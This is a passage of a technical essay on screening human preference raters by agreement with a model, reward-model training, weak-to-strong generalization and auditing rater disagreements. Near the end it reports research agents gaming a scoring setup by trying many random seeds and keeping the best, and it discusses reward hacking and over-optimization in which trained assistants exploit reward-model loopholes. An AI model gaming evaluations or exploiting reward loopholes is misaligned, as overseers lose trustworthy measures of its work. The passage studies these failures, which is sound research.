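The tagging experiment shows how large the effect can be with human labels. GPT-4's output had an average F1 score of 0.47 against tags from unassisted workers, but the same output scored 0.79 against tags from workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. The score for Llama 3.1's output likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the labels came from workers who had seen Llama's suggestions.

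A shared bias can also affect tests of whether a model is fit to replace human raters. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) propose a test that replaces one human label on each item with an LLM's and measures agreement within the panel. The LLM passes if agreement doesn't fall by more than a small margin. They list bias shared by the humans and the LLM as a limitation of every test that relies on human annotations. In their simulation of such a bias, however, LLMs that were worse than the humans passed less than 5% of the time.

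However, that simulation did not choose the humans by their agreement with the LLM. In the mixed pool after the cut at 0.70, two random raters agree with each other on 79% of items, while the screening model agrees with the raters on 84%. Replacing a rater with the model would therefore raise agreement, and with enough items the model would pass, even though it is less accurate than the raters (80% versus 84%).

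## What can a reward model learn where the screening model is wrong?

Selection leaves some corrective labels in the training data, and a reward model can learn from them. Suppose the screening model is the current reward model, and it gives the $96 response in the shirt example a probability of 0.9, which is a gap of 2.20 points in favour of the wrong answer. Further training may reverse this gap, depending on how far each label moves it and how many retained raters choose the $100 response.

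### The pull of a single label

Each small training step changes the gap in proportion to the slope of the penalty. For the penalty −log P, the slope is 1 − P, where P is the probability that the reward model already gives to the rater's choice. A label that repeats the mistake about the shirt therefore pulls the gap with a strength of 0.1, and a label for the $100 response pulls it the other way with a strength of 0.9, so one corrective label offsets nine that agree with the model. This advantage shrinks as the gap closes, and at a gap of zero every label pulls with a strength of 0.5.

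A mistaken disagreement harms the reward model as much as a correct one helps it, because the formula doesn't depend on which response is correct. If the reward model gives 0.9 to the correct response and a rater picks the other one, that label pulls with a strength of 0.9, and it takes nine correct labels to offset it. In the mixed pool of experts, followers and careless raters, slightly more than half of the labels that contradict the screening model are mistakes. The cut at 0.70 lowers that share to three in eight, but the cut at 0.80 raises it to two in three.

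Developers could try to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart during training. The method in *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates the probability that each label is wrong. When the researchers reversed 20% of the labels at random, the average estimate was 0.473 for the reversed labels and 0.197 for the others. Given one reversed label and one unreversed label, the method assigned the higher probability to the reversed one about 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Random reversals are also a fairly easy case, because they are unrelated to the model's own mistakes. If a model has learned that the $96 response is better, a similar check would presumably flag the correct label.

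The change in a real reward model also depends on how differently it represents the two responses. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that each update depends on the pull multiplied by the model's sensitivity to the pair, which is closely tied to the distance between the two representations. A refusal and a harmful answer are far apart, so a label on that pair causes a large update. The model may represent two programs that differ by one logical error almost identically, so a label on them causes a small update even if the model has ranked them wrongly. Of the four categories in RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs, reasoning produced the smallest updates. Giving more weight to pairs with close representations improved results on that category by more than 5% in some experiments.

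Subtle errors of this kind are plausibly the ones a screening model misses, so corrective labels may often fall on pairs that produce weak updates. Right and wrong labels on the same pair are weakened equally, which slows the correction without changing its direction. A training run of fixed length may therefore end before the reward model reverses the ranking.

### The gap that many labels produce

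Suppose a share p of the retained raters choose the correct response and the reward model gives that response a probability of q. The average pull of a label towards the correct response is then:

p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q

The gap therefore keeps moving until q equals p, so the best-fitting gap is the log odds of the retained pool's choices. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) derives the same kind of balance for a whole set of compared items, where the opposing pulls on each item cancel out at the best fit.

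For items the screening model gets wrong, p is the retained pool's a_W. The table shows the resulting gaps for the mixed pool, where a positive gap favours the correct response.

| Retained pool | a_W | Gap where the model is wrong | Gap where the model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All raters, equal weight | 0.567 | +0.27 | +1.73 |
| Weighted by A | 0.519 | +0.08 | +1.87 |
| Weighted by 2A − 1 | 0.430 | −0.28 | +2.17 |
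| Cut at 0.70 | 0.500 | 0 | +2.51 |
| Cut at 0.80 | 0.100 | −2.20 | +2.94 |

When trained on labels from all the raters, the reward model eventually ranks the correct response first by a small margin. With an agreement cutoff of 0.70, it ends up with no preference, and with a cutoff of 0.80, it stays as confident in the wrong answer as it was at the start. Nine in ten of the followers' labels repeat the mistake with a pull of 0.1 each, and the tenth opposes it with a pull of 0.9, so the gap between the two responses' scores doesn't change. Every form of selection widens the gap on items the screening model gets right, but the reward model already ranks those correctly when trained on all the raters.

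When the screening model gets an item wrong, the labels can correct the reward model only if the retained pool's a_W is above one half. Weighting raters can prevent this correction even if none are removed. The weight 2A − 1 makes the labels slightly more accurate overall, but it gives followers enough influence to turn a small lead for the correct response into a small lead for the wrong one.

The figures for a_W are averages, but the rule applies to each item separately. If 90% of the labels were right on half of the screening model's mistakes and 23% on the other half, the average would still be about 0.57. The reward model would learn the right ranking on the first half and the wrong one on the second.

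*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proved a general version of the rule for binary labels. If each label is flipped at random with a probability that can vary by item but is always below one half, the classifier that does best on the resulting labels also does best on the clean ones. The proof assumes plenty of data and a classifier flexible enough to fit it.

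They also show that the guarantee weakens as rater accuracy on the hardest items falls toward 50%, and disappears at 50%. A classifier trained on noisy labels usually falls somewhat short of the best possible accuracy on those labels. On clean labels, the shortfall can be up to 1/(1 − 2ρ) times as large, where ρ is the highest flip probability on any item. If raters are wrong at most 10% of the time on any item, the factor is 1.25. If they are wrong 43.3% of the time on the hardest items, as in the full mixed pool, it is 7.5.

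Theory about reward models often assumes the one-half rule. For example, one result in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) assumes that annotators pick the better response at least half the time, however close the two are in quality, and more often as the gap grows. A pool of followers violates this assumption on most of the screening model's mistakes, including pairs where the correct response is much better.

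Errors spread evenly over the data do less damage. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports an average RewardBench accuracy of 0.843 for reward models trained on the original labels, 0.757 when half the labels were random, and 0.532, close to chance, when all were. If the original labels were correct, about three quarters of the labels in the half-random set were still correct. That is slightly less than the followers' 78% accuracy, but random errors leave the correct response with a majority on every kind of item. The followers' errors instead give the wrong response a majority wherever the followers usually share the screening model's mistake.

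The log-odds limit assumes several labels per pair, or many pairs that the reward model treats alike. When a pair has only one label and no similar pairs, nothing contradicts that label, so training can keep widening the gap between the two responses' scores. *Mind the Gap* (2026) proves this for direct preference optimization when the labels on a finite set of pairs never conflict and the model can rank every pair as labelled. Multiplying the model's internal scores by ever larger numbers then widens the gaps without limit. One careless label could in principle produce as large a gap as a unanimous vote, although developers usually stop training long before that.

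### The cost of leaving the pool unscreened

Keeping every rater in the mixed pool preserves a majority for the correct response, but it takes many labels to reveal so small a majority. If 56.7% of labels are right on a pair, a developer needs about 150 of them for the majority to be right 95% of the time. The number follows from an approximate formula, in which 1.645 is the number of standard errors that gives 95%:

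labels needed ≈ 1.645² × p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

The number of labels needed falls quickly as accuracy rises, from about 65 at 60% accuracy to 15 at 70% and three at 90%. After either cut, no number of labels is enough.

Developers also don't know in advance which pairs the screening model gets wrong, so they would have to buy 150 labels for every pair or find the doubtful ones another way. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used a team of fewer than 20 trained annotators, who together produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each. At those rates, 150 labels would cost $15 to $105 per pair, and the team would finish only 13 to 20 pairs a week.

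Most preference datasets fall far short of this. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* notes that developers typically compare each response with only one other, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons. By contrast, a public leaderboard that ranks whole models collected 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models. A reward model has to make up for the shortage by combining labels from similar pairs. If 150 pairs contain the same kind of mistake and the model treats them alike, one label on each could teach it as much as 150 labels on one pair.

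### Collecting more data where the reward model fails

*Skywork-Reward-V2* is the closest large test of whether people can correct a reward model while models filter the data. It filters preference pairs rather than selecting raters, so it provides evidence about which model makes a good reference but no direct evidence about raters' agreement rates. Skywork AI gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources, kept 26 million, and then trained eight reward models with the standard Bradley-Terry loss. The largest has 8 billion parameters.

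In the first stage, people labelled some of the pairs under a strict protocol. Several LLMs labelled others, and the team repeated the following steps over eight rounds:

1. Train a reward model on the pairs that the LLMs labelled.
2. Test it on the pairs that people labelled.
3. For each of these human-labelled pairs, retrieve similar pairs from the unchecked data, with more for those on which the reward model did badly.
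4. Have the LLMs label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

The number of similar pairs the pipeline retrieves depends on p, the probability that the reward model gives to the human choice. If p is 0.5 or less, the pipeline retrieves eight. If p is higher, it retrieves 8(1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs when p is 0.6 and one when p is 0.9. The factor 1 − p is the pull of the human label. The Bradley-Terry penalty already gives a surprising label more influence on its own pair, and the retrieval rule also adds more similar pairs to the training data for such a label.

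When a Skywork annotator's label contradicts the reward model, for example by favoring the $100 response when the model scores the $96 one higher, the pipeline looks for eight more similar pairs. Under selection by agreement, the same label would lower the annotator's score. But a careless mistake would also bring in eight more pairs, and the human-labelled examples in the prompt could then lead the LLMs to repeat the mistake.

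The second stage used no people. The team trained a separate "gold" reward model on only the human-verified pairs, then used it to check tens of millions of other pairs. One of the stage's two filters kept a pair if the original label agreed with the gold model and with either the best reward model from the first stage or the LLM judges. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the largest model's average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

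### How much did human labels add?

The team tested the parts of its method separately, but only in the first of the eight rounds, because repeating the whole pipeline would have taken too long. Filtering by LLMs alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which may be chance variation in training. Human curation raised the score 2.3 points above that of the initial reward model. Adding similar human-labelled examples to the LLMs' prompts raised it 0.9 points above LLM labelling without them.

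Human labels improved the reward model only slightly when annotators had no help. In a separate test, the same annotators labelled three sets of pairs with three levels of help. The reward model improved by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 1.1 points when they also saw LLM-written notes on the task and on what a good response should contain. It improved by 3.2 points with the full protocol, which required a web search for factual claims and had an LLM check code by running it.

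The 0.4-point gain could come from differences between the sets, since reward models trained on the three sets before the test differed by up to 0.6 points. The 3.2-point gain is too large for those differences alone to explain. It suggests that a rater's disagreement with a model is more useful when the rater has checked the answer than when the rater has only read the two responses. In the one-half rule, checking may raise a_W directly by helping raters notice errors that they and the model would otherwise share.

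The team also compared several ways of labelling with the labels in its human-verified set.

| Labelling method | Agreement, objective pairs | Agreement, subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without LLM tools | 81% | 76% |
| LLMs with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| LLMs with human curation and retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |

People without LLM tools matched the verified labels less often than LLMs with human guidance. Part of the difference may come from how the team made those labels. Annotators could consult LLMs and worked from guidelines drafted by LLMs, though the protocol banned them from relying fully on an LLM and made them responsible for the final choice. If an LLM misled both the annotators and the LLM judges, their shared error would count as agreement.

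### Which model should the labels agree with?

The team then checked whether filtering by agreement with a model kept the right labels. It asked people to judge a sample of pairs that a filter had kept and pairs whose labels the filter had reversed. The table shows how often people agreed with each decision.

| Model used as the filter | Agreement with kept labels | Agreement with reversed labels |
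|---|---|---|
| Older reward model, 8 billion parameters | 69% | 57% |
| Older reward model, 27 billion parameters | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Best first-stage model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best first-stage model and gold model | 86% | 92% |

People supported only 57% of the smaller, older model's label reversals, so a developer who relied on it would have replaced many good labels with bad ones. Its agreement was also weak evidence that a label was right, since people supported only 69% of the labels it kept. With the combined filter, people supported 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversals.

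Adding a second older model, more than three times as large as the first, didn't help. The two belong to the same series of reward models and may share many errors, so their agreement may add little information. The gold model alone did much better. It was trained only on human-verified pairs, and the verification protocol gave annotators ways to find out when a plausible response was wrong. The best first-stage model, trained on LLM labels guided by human examples, did better than the older models but worse than the gold model.

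These comparisons don't isolate the cause of the improvement, because the new models differ from the older ones in several ways, including the amount of training data. If the people who judged the filters followed the same guidelines as the annotators who trained the gold model, some of the agreement would reflect those shared guidelines. Even so, the range in the table is wide enough to show that agreement with a reward model isn't a sign of a good label just because the model looks competent.

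Another test removed human guidance and filtered the same data with only the current reward model and the LLMs. The table shows the average benchmark score after the eighth round, with and without reversed labels in the training data.

| Training data | Without reversed labels | With reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Filtered without human guidance | 74.2 | 74.5 |

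The unfiltered data scored 72.2, so filtering without human guidance still raised the score by two points. The larger difference is in the reversed labels, which added four points when human judgments had guided the filter and only 0.3 when they had not. In most of the earlier rounds without human guidance, adding reversed labels slightly lowered the score. A reward model that reverses labels based on its own mistakes will reverse some that could have corrected it, which may explain the difference.

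### The limits of benchmark averages

A reward model can score higher on average without improving on the items its reference got wrong. Those items may be a small part of the benchmark, and a gain elsewhere can hide a loss on them, as it does in the mixed pool after the cut at 0.70. To measure correction directly, the team would have needed to find pairs that the older reward model got wrong, establish the right answers independently, and score the new models on those pairs alone.

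Averages also combine different abilities. The team combined all the LLMs from its annotation system into a single judge and compared that judge with the team's best reward model. The reward model had the higher average, at 88.6 against 86.0, but the LLM judge did better on the two benchmarks that focus on correct answers, scoring 89.6 against 87.2 on one and 87.8 against 83.4 on the other. The reward model's lead came from the remaining benchmarks, many of which concern preferences or style. The models that helped label the data were still ahead on questions of fact, mathematics and code, where the idea of a corrective label is clearest.

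The choice of benchmark matters too. The team compared 31 open reward models and found that improvements on RewardBench from about 80 to above 90 didn't reliably carry over to newer tests. It also had people judge a private set of pairs, and its main 8-billion-parameter reward model agreed with them 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. A Llama model trained with that reward model averaged 40.9 on four tests of assistants, compared with 34.4 when trained with the older 27-billion-parameter reward model. These results make it less likely that the gains exist only on reward-model benchmarks, although two of the four tests come from Arena-Hard, which relies on an LLM judge.

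The human-verified pairs were also unusually clear. Annotators prioritized pairs that the LLMs had classed as objective and uncontroversial, and discarded pairs they couldn't decide on. The team concedes that following set guidelines for each pair may leave out minority preferences. The team's strongest results therefore concern cases where a careful person can work out which response is better. They are weaker grounds for trusting a model that overrules a rater about tone or length.

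## Can a reward model become better than the model that screened its raters?

Some proposals for supervising advanced AI depend on each generation of models improving on the one before. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modeling for tasks that people can't judge unaided. Developers first use people's feedback to train an assistant on simpler tasks. That assistant then helps people judge the work of a more capable assistant, which helps them judge the next one. For example, people training a model to write fantasy novels could use earlier assistants to summarise each novel's plot and check its prose.

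People do a smaller share of the judging at each step. Leike and colleagues leave open whether one assistant's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next, or whether the process can correct itself. Correction requires judgment that the current model lacks. Leike and colleagues suggest using several models together or training models to look for mistakes, but human raters are the most obvious source of that judgment. If developers keep only the raters who agree with the current model, they may lose the judgments that would correct it.

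### Two rounds of selection

This could happen over two rounds with the mixed pool of experts, followers and careless raters. Developers first screen the raters with a model that is right on 80 of every 100 items. They train a second model on the resulting labels, then use it to screen the same raters again. Suppose labels are plentiful and the second model can distinguish the items the first model gets right from those it gets wrong.

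If developers skip the first screening, 85% of labels are correct on the items the first model gets right and 57% on those it gets wrong. Most labels favour the correct response in both groups, so the second model learns to rank it first every time. A rater's agreement with the second model therefore equals the rater's accuracy, which is 0.90 for the expert, 0.78 for the follower and 0.70 for the careless rater. An agreement cutoff of 0.80 now keeps only the experts. A third model trained on their labels would favour the correct response by 2.20 points on the first model's mistakes, compared with 0.27 for the second model.

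If developers instead apply the cut at 0.80 in the first round, only followers remain. The second model learns the right answer on the same 80 items as the first and the wrong answer on the same 20. The follower's agreement rate with it is again 0.94 and the expert's is 0.74, so the same cut keeps the same people, and further rounds produce the same model however many labels developers buy.

| Selection in the first round | Correct labels where the first model is wrong | Second model's accuracy | Expert's agreement with the second model | Follower's agreement with the second model |
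|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 100% | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Weighted by A | 52% | 100% | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Weighted by 2A − 1 | 43% | 80% | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Cut at 0.70 | 50% | about 90% | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Cut at 0.80 | 10% | 80% | 0.74 | 0.94 |

After the cut at 0.70, the second model has no preference on the first model's mistakes. If it guesses, it will be right on about half of them, which raises its accuracy from 80% to about 90%. But the follower still scores higher than the expert. If developers respond to the better model by raising the cutoff to 0.85, they will drop the experts, and the third model will repeat all the first model's mistakes.

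These results depend on three assumptions. Followers must make up less than about 43% of the unscreened pool, or the correct response loses its majority on the first model's mistakes. There must be enough labels to detect a majority of 57%. The raters must also judge as they did before, without learning what the screening model rewards.

To outperform the first model, the second must also be able to detect when the first is wrong. Suppose the first model always scores the warmer response higher, and the second can detect warmth but can't check arithmetic. The second can then only follow the first model's rule or reverse it. About 77% of the labels from unscreened raters match that rule, so the second model will follow it and, like the first, be right on 80% of items.

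### When a student outperforms its supervisor

The example also assumes that the second model learns everything from the labels. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. It may already be able to calculate the shirt's original price, and may need the labels only to learn that correct arithmetic matters here. A large model could then be more accurate than both the labels it trained on and the smaller model that screened the raters.

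Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether this happens with models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. They trained a small supervisor on correct labels and had it label new examples, then trained a larger student on the supervisor's labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on the correct labels, and treated its performance as the ceiling. Their main measure was the share of the gap that the student closed:

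performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that only copies its supervisor recovers none of it.

Students almost always did better than their supervisors, but the size of the gain depended on the task. Across 22 sets of language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, recovery was close to zero with the weakest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the supervisor and student were closer in size.

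Recovery was lowest for reward models trained on ChatGPT's preference data. Students typically recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. In the team's closest test to a recursive scheme, they moved up through intermediate model sizes, with each model labelling data for the next. This helped with chess, but preliminary tests found no improvement for reward models.

First training the student on the text of the conversations and responses, without preference labels, raised recovery by 10 to 20 percentage points. Recovery reached 30% to 40% when the team also stopped training at the best moment, but they needed the correct labels to find that moment. These models are old, and later work has improved on the methods.

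Burns and colleagues found that students also copied some of their supervisors' errors. A perfect student would agree with its supervisor only as often as the supervisor was right, for the same reason that a perfect rater has an agreement rate of m. Actual students often agreed more than that, so some matches must have been shared errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, and a method that encouraged students to be confident in their own answers reduced copying further. For the weakest supervisor and the largest student, that method raised median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

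When the student reward model was much larger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had seen all the data once. The student first learned the task and then its supervisor's mistakes. The team expected that with unlimited data the student would imitate its supervisor perfectly and do no better than it. In the two-round example, having many labels helps when most of them are right, but here more labels give the student more evidence of the supervisor's mistakes.

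Theoretical work offers similar explanations. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that the student should not be overtrained on weak labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the advantages that other theories give the student: greater capacity, stronger limits on how closely it can fit the labels, or training that stops early. Training a reward model for longer to get more from expensive labels may therefore reduce its advantage over the screening model.

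### Why random errors are easier to overcome

When errors are random, most pairs of a similar kind are still labelled correctly, so a student that learns what those pairs have in common will ignore the exceptions. But if the errors all occur on pairs where the wrong response is warmer, the student can fit the labels better by learning to prefer warmth, and more data makes that pattern easier to learn.

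Burns and colleagues tested this with a simple classifier trained on a language model's internal representations of science questions. They varied the type of error in the labels:

- When the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, the student could reproduce its answers exactly. The student did little better than the supervisor.
- When the team instead reversed correct labels at random to reach the same accuracy, the student did much better than its labels.
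- When the team added random reversals to the answers of a reproducible supervisor, the student removed much of the noise but ended close to the supervisor's original accuracy.

The mixture resembles a pool of careless raters and followers. With enough labels, a reward model can average out much of the careless raters' noise, but not the followers' shared errors.

In another test, the team added the weak supervisor's answer to every prompt, which made it trivial to copy. Average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2%. The method that encouraged confidence recovered only about 5%, compared with 80% on the original tasks. A new reward model built from the same language model as the screening model may be closer to this situation than a model with different training, because it already has the features that caused the screening model's errors.

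Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that a linear student trained on numerical scores inherits the part of its supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's squared error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. The supervisors' accuracy alone is therefore not enough to predict what the student will learn.

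They also prove that unlimited unlabelled data can't reveal an error that all the supervisors share. Suppose two supervisors give a response scores of 7 and 9. If the correct score is 8, their errors are −1 and +1. If it is 6, their errors are +1 and +3. The scores are the same in both cases, so only outside information, such as a correct label, can distinguish them. For the same reason, agreement among the retained raters can't reveal an error they all share.

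### Do differing mistakes help?

If a student can filter out errors that it wouldn't make itself, it should gain more from a supervisor whose mistakes differ from its own. Goel and colleagues tested this with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks, using supervisors with 1 to 3 billion parameters and students with 7 to 9 billion. They measured each pair's similarity with a version of error consistency that also uses the probability each model gives to each answer.

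Students improved more on tasks where their mistakes were less like the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but much of this reflects differences in accuracy between student and supervisor. After the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, which is still statistically significant.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
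| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The students recovered a little under half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers compared the student with a copy trained on correct labels. The student was right on 71.9% of the items that the supervisor got wrong and the copy got right, so it must have relied on its own knowledge. It was also right on 42.2% of the items that the supervisor got right and the copy got wrong, so it had apparently learned something from the supervisor that it would not have learned from correct labels.

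Raters who are right where the model is wrong may offer this second kind of benefit, but selection by agreement favours raters whose mistakes resemble the model's. However, the study used only models as supervisors, and Goel and colleagues say they found a correlation rather than a cause. To test for a cause, they would need to make a supervisor's errors less similar to the student's without changing the supervisor's ability, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

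### Recent tests with preference data

Reward models have done both better and worse in recent work than in the 2023 study. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models on human preferences, used them to relabel other pairs, and trained 8-billion-parameter student models on the new labels. They tested the students on the original dataset and on other datasets about the same broad quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness.

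A student could outperform its supervisor on familiar data without doing so elsewhere. One Qwen student trained on harmlessness labels beat its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on the original dataset but by only 0.52 points on another. With labels from a different harmlessness dataset, the method that encourages confidence recovered 1,537% of the gap on the original data. This percentage is so large only because the ceiling was barely above the supervisor, so it is almost meaningless. The same method had a negative transfer score on another dataset.

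Le and colleagues got steadier results by penalising the student when training moved its internal representations far from where they started. This method came first or tied for first in 41 of 60 comparisons. However, one student trained this way beat its supervisor by 4.69 points on one unfamiliar dataset and fell 2.61 points behind on another. A reward model that outperforms its screening model on one set of prompts may therefore lose that advantage when users ask for different things. *Trust Functions* (2026) also notes that confidently wrong labels can do much more damage when the test data differ from the training data.

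The best result so far comes from AI agents that searched for training methods. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, covered in the newsletter Import AI in April 2026) used a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods on chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% within five more days, for about $18,000.

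This is strong evidence that a student can do far better than a weak supervisor on preference data, but the figure may be too high. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and the researchers caught them trying many random seeds and keeping the best. The leading method also worked on mathematics and code, while another worked only on mathematics. When the team tried one of the better methods on a preference dataset using Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production systems, the gain was 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. The larger model's own preferences on those pairs were too weak to correct the labels.

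One of the agents' methods, which recovered 93% of the gap, sharply reduces the weight of labels that conflict with a signal inside the student. This form of label filtering makes sense here because the student knows much more than its supervisor. If a rater knows more than the model about a pair, the same filter would discard a label the model could learn from. The success of these methods therefore supports trusting a model over weaker labellers, but not over experts.

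### Optimising against the remaining errors

Even a reward model that improves on its screening model will make some errors when developers use it to train an assistant. Training makes high-scoring responses more common, whether or not the scores are correct. The assistant therefore learns to produce more of the bad responses that the reward model scores too high, while good responses that it scores too low only become less common.

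Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original assistant. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best possible policy, meaning the assistant's probabilities of giving each response, follows a simple rule for any two responses:

new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap / β)

Suppose the original assistant gives the warm but wrong $96 answer to the shirt problem 10% of the time and the correct $100 answer otherwise. A reward model trained on followers' labels scores the wrong answer 2.20 points higher. Training with β = 1 raises the share of wrong answers to 50%. With β = 0.5, which lets the assistant move further from its original behavior, the share rises to 90%. If the labels came from the full mixed pool, the correct answer would score 0.27 points higher, and the share of wrong answers would fall to about 8% with β = 1 or 6% with β = 0.5. The reward model's average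 accuracy on old responses may be a poor predictor of these changes, because training changes which responses the assistant produces.

In the harmful stage of this process, called over-optimization, the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2023), who used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. As training moved the assistant further from its starting point, the gold score rose and then declined. Work on methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, has found a similar pattern. Because Gao and colleagues used a model as the judge, their experiment measures how far one model's scores drift from another's, not from human judgments.

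Leike and colleagues describe an older experiment with Atari games in which researchers stopped updating a reward model and used it to train a new player from scratch. The reward model's estimate of the player's performance kept rising while the actual game score collapsed. Leike and colleagues recommend collecting feedback throughout training so that people can correct loopholes in the reward model as the player finds them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimization, although each round helps less than the one before.

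Selecting raters by agreement could weaken this remedy. A loophole is a bad response that the reward model scores highly, so a rater who rejects it in favour of a better response disagrees with the model. As the assistant produces more such responses, the reward model will be right on a smaller share of the new pairs. As with the batch of hard items, this lowers the expert's agreement rate far more than the follower's. Raters who notice the loophole are then more likely to fail the screen, which leaves fewer labels for closing it in the next reward model.

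### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have selected preference raters by their agreement with a model and then tested the resulting reward model on the pairs the screening model got wrong. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports a related experiment that selected individual labels, rather than raters, by a weak model's confidence. For one pair of small models, training on the 30% of labels in which the weak model was most confident gave an average score of 70.0, compared with 66.7 for all its labels and 65.7 for human labels.

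That result suggests that keeping a model's confident judgments can improve average performance, even compared with human labels. However, the experiment did not score raters, and it used another reward model as the standard. It is also unclear from the averages whether the stronger model corrected the weak one's mistakes or only reproduced its better judgments more consistently.

A direct test would need response pairs with answers that researchers can check independently, and many labels from each identified rater. Researchers could train one reward model on labels from randomly chosen raters and another on the same number of labels from raters with high agreement rates, then compare the two on pairs the screening model got wrong. The comparison would use raters and pairs that played no part in the selection. Researchers could run the test once with reward models built from the screener's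 language model and again with reward models built from a more capable one, to see how far the language model's existing knowledge makes up for the corrective labels missing from the training data.

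## How can raters be screened without losing correct disagreement?

An agreement rate counts every disagreement with the screening model against the rater, even when the rater corrects the model's mistake. Developers can avoid this by checking which label was correct in each disagreement, or by scoring raters on something other than the model's choices.

### Auditing disagreements

For an audit, developers draw a random sample of the pairs on which a rater disagreed with the model, and someone establishes which choice was correct. The rater's score is the share of these disagreements in which the rater was right:

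share right = (1 − m)·a_W / [(1 − m)·a_W + m·(1 − a_R)]

The numerator counts the corrective labels, and the denominator counts those labels plus the rater's mistakes on items the model gets right. The table shows the result for the expert, the follower and the careless rater when m is 0.8.

| Rater | Agreement with the model | Disagreements per 100 labels | Disagreements where the rater is right | Agreements where both are right |
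|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.74 | 26 | 69% | 97% |
| Follower | 0.94 | 6 | 33% | 81% |
| Careless rater | 0.62 | 38 | 37% | 90% |

The follower has the highest agreement rate, but the expert leads the other two raters by more than 30 points in the audit. With 50 audited disagreements, the expert's share has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a lead of that size. The expert has to label about 190 pairs to produce 50 disagreements, and the follower more than 800.

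The share of correct disagreements doesn't separate the follower from the careless rater, although the follower is more accurate overall. The number of disagreements supplies the missing information. Each correct disagreement puts the rater one item ahead of the model, and each wrong one puts the rater one item behind, so:

(correct disagreements − wrong disagreements) / all labels = p − m

Per 100 labels, the expert gets 10 more right than the model, the follower 2 fewer and the careless rater 10 fewer. Developers can rank raters by accuracy this way without knowing m. With 50 audits for each rater, the standard errors of these differences are about 3.4, 0.8 and 5.2 points.

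Checking the follower's disagreements still doesn't measure how many errors the follower shares with the model. Of the follower's 94 agreements per 100 labels, 18 are mistakes, and a sample of disagreements can't include any of them. If the model were right on 96% of items, a rater who shared only two of its errors could produce the same six disagreements, two right and four wrong. Developers therefore also need to check some labels that match the model. A sample of 50 such labels would contain about 10 mistakes for the follower and one or two for the expert.

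The best way to divide the audits depends on the rater. Checking 50 disagreements and 50 agreements estimates the expert's accuracy with a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for 100 labels drawn at random. For the follower, the same division raises the standard error from 4.1 to 5.2 points, because half the audits go to the 6% of labels that disagree with the model.

The share of disagreements in which a rater is right also depends on how accurate the model is on those items. The expert is right in 86% of disagreements when the model's accuracy, m, is 0.6, but in only 32% when m is 0.95, because a very accurate model makes few mistakes for the expert to correct. A rule that raters must be right in at least half their disagreements would exclude the expert from a batch of easy items, so developers should compare raters only on items of similar difficulty.

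*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes a similar audit. Seven student volunteers spent about two years checking the categories of 400,000 documents. The project lead reviewed every label they marked as wrong or uncertain, but only a sample of those they accepted. The project counted unresolved labels separately, as neither right nor wrong. An audit of preference labels needs a similar category for pairs where either choice is defensible, because otherwise the rater's score would depend on the auditor's taste.

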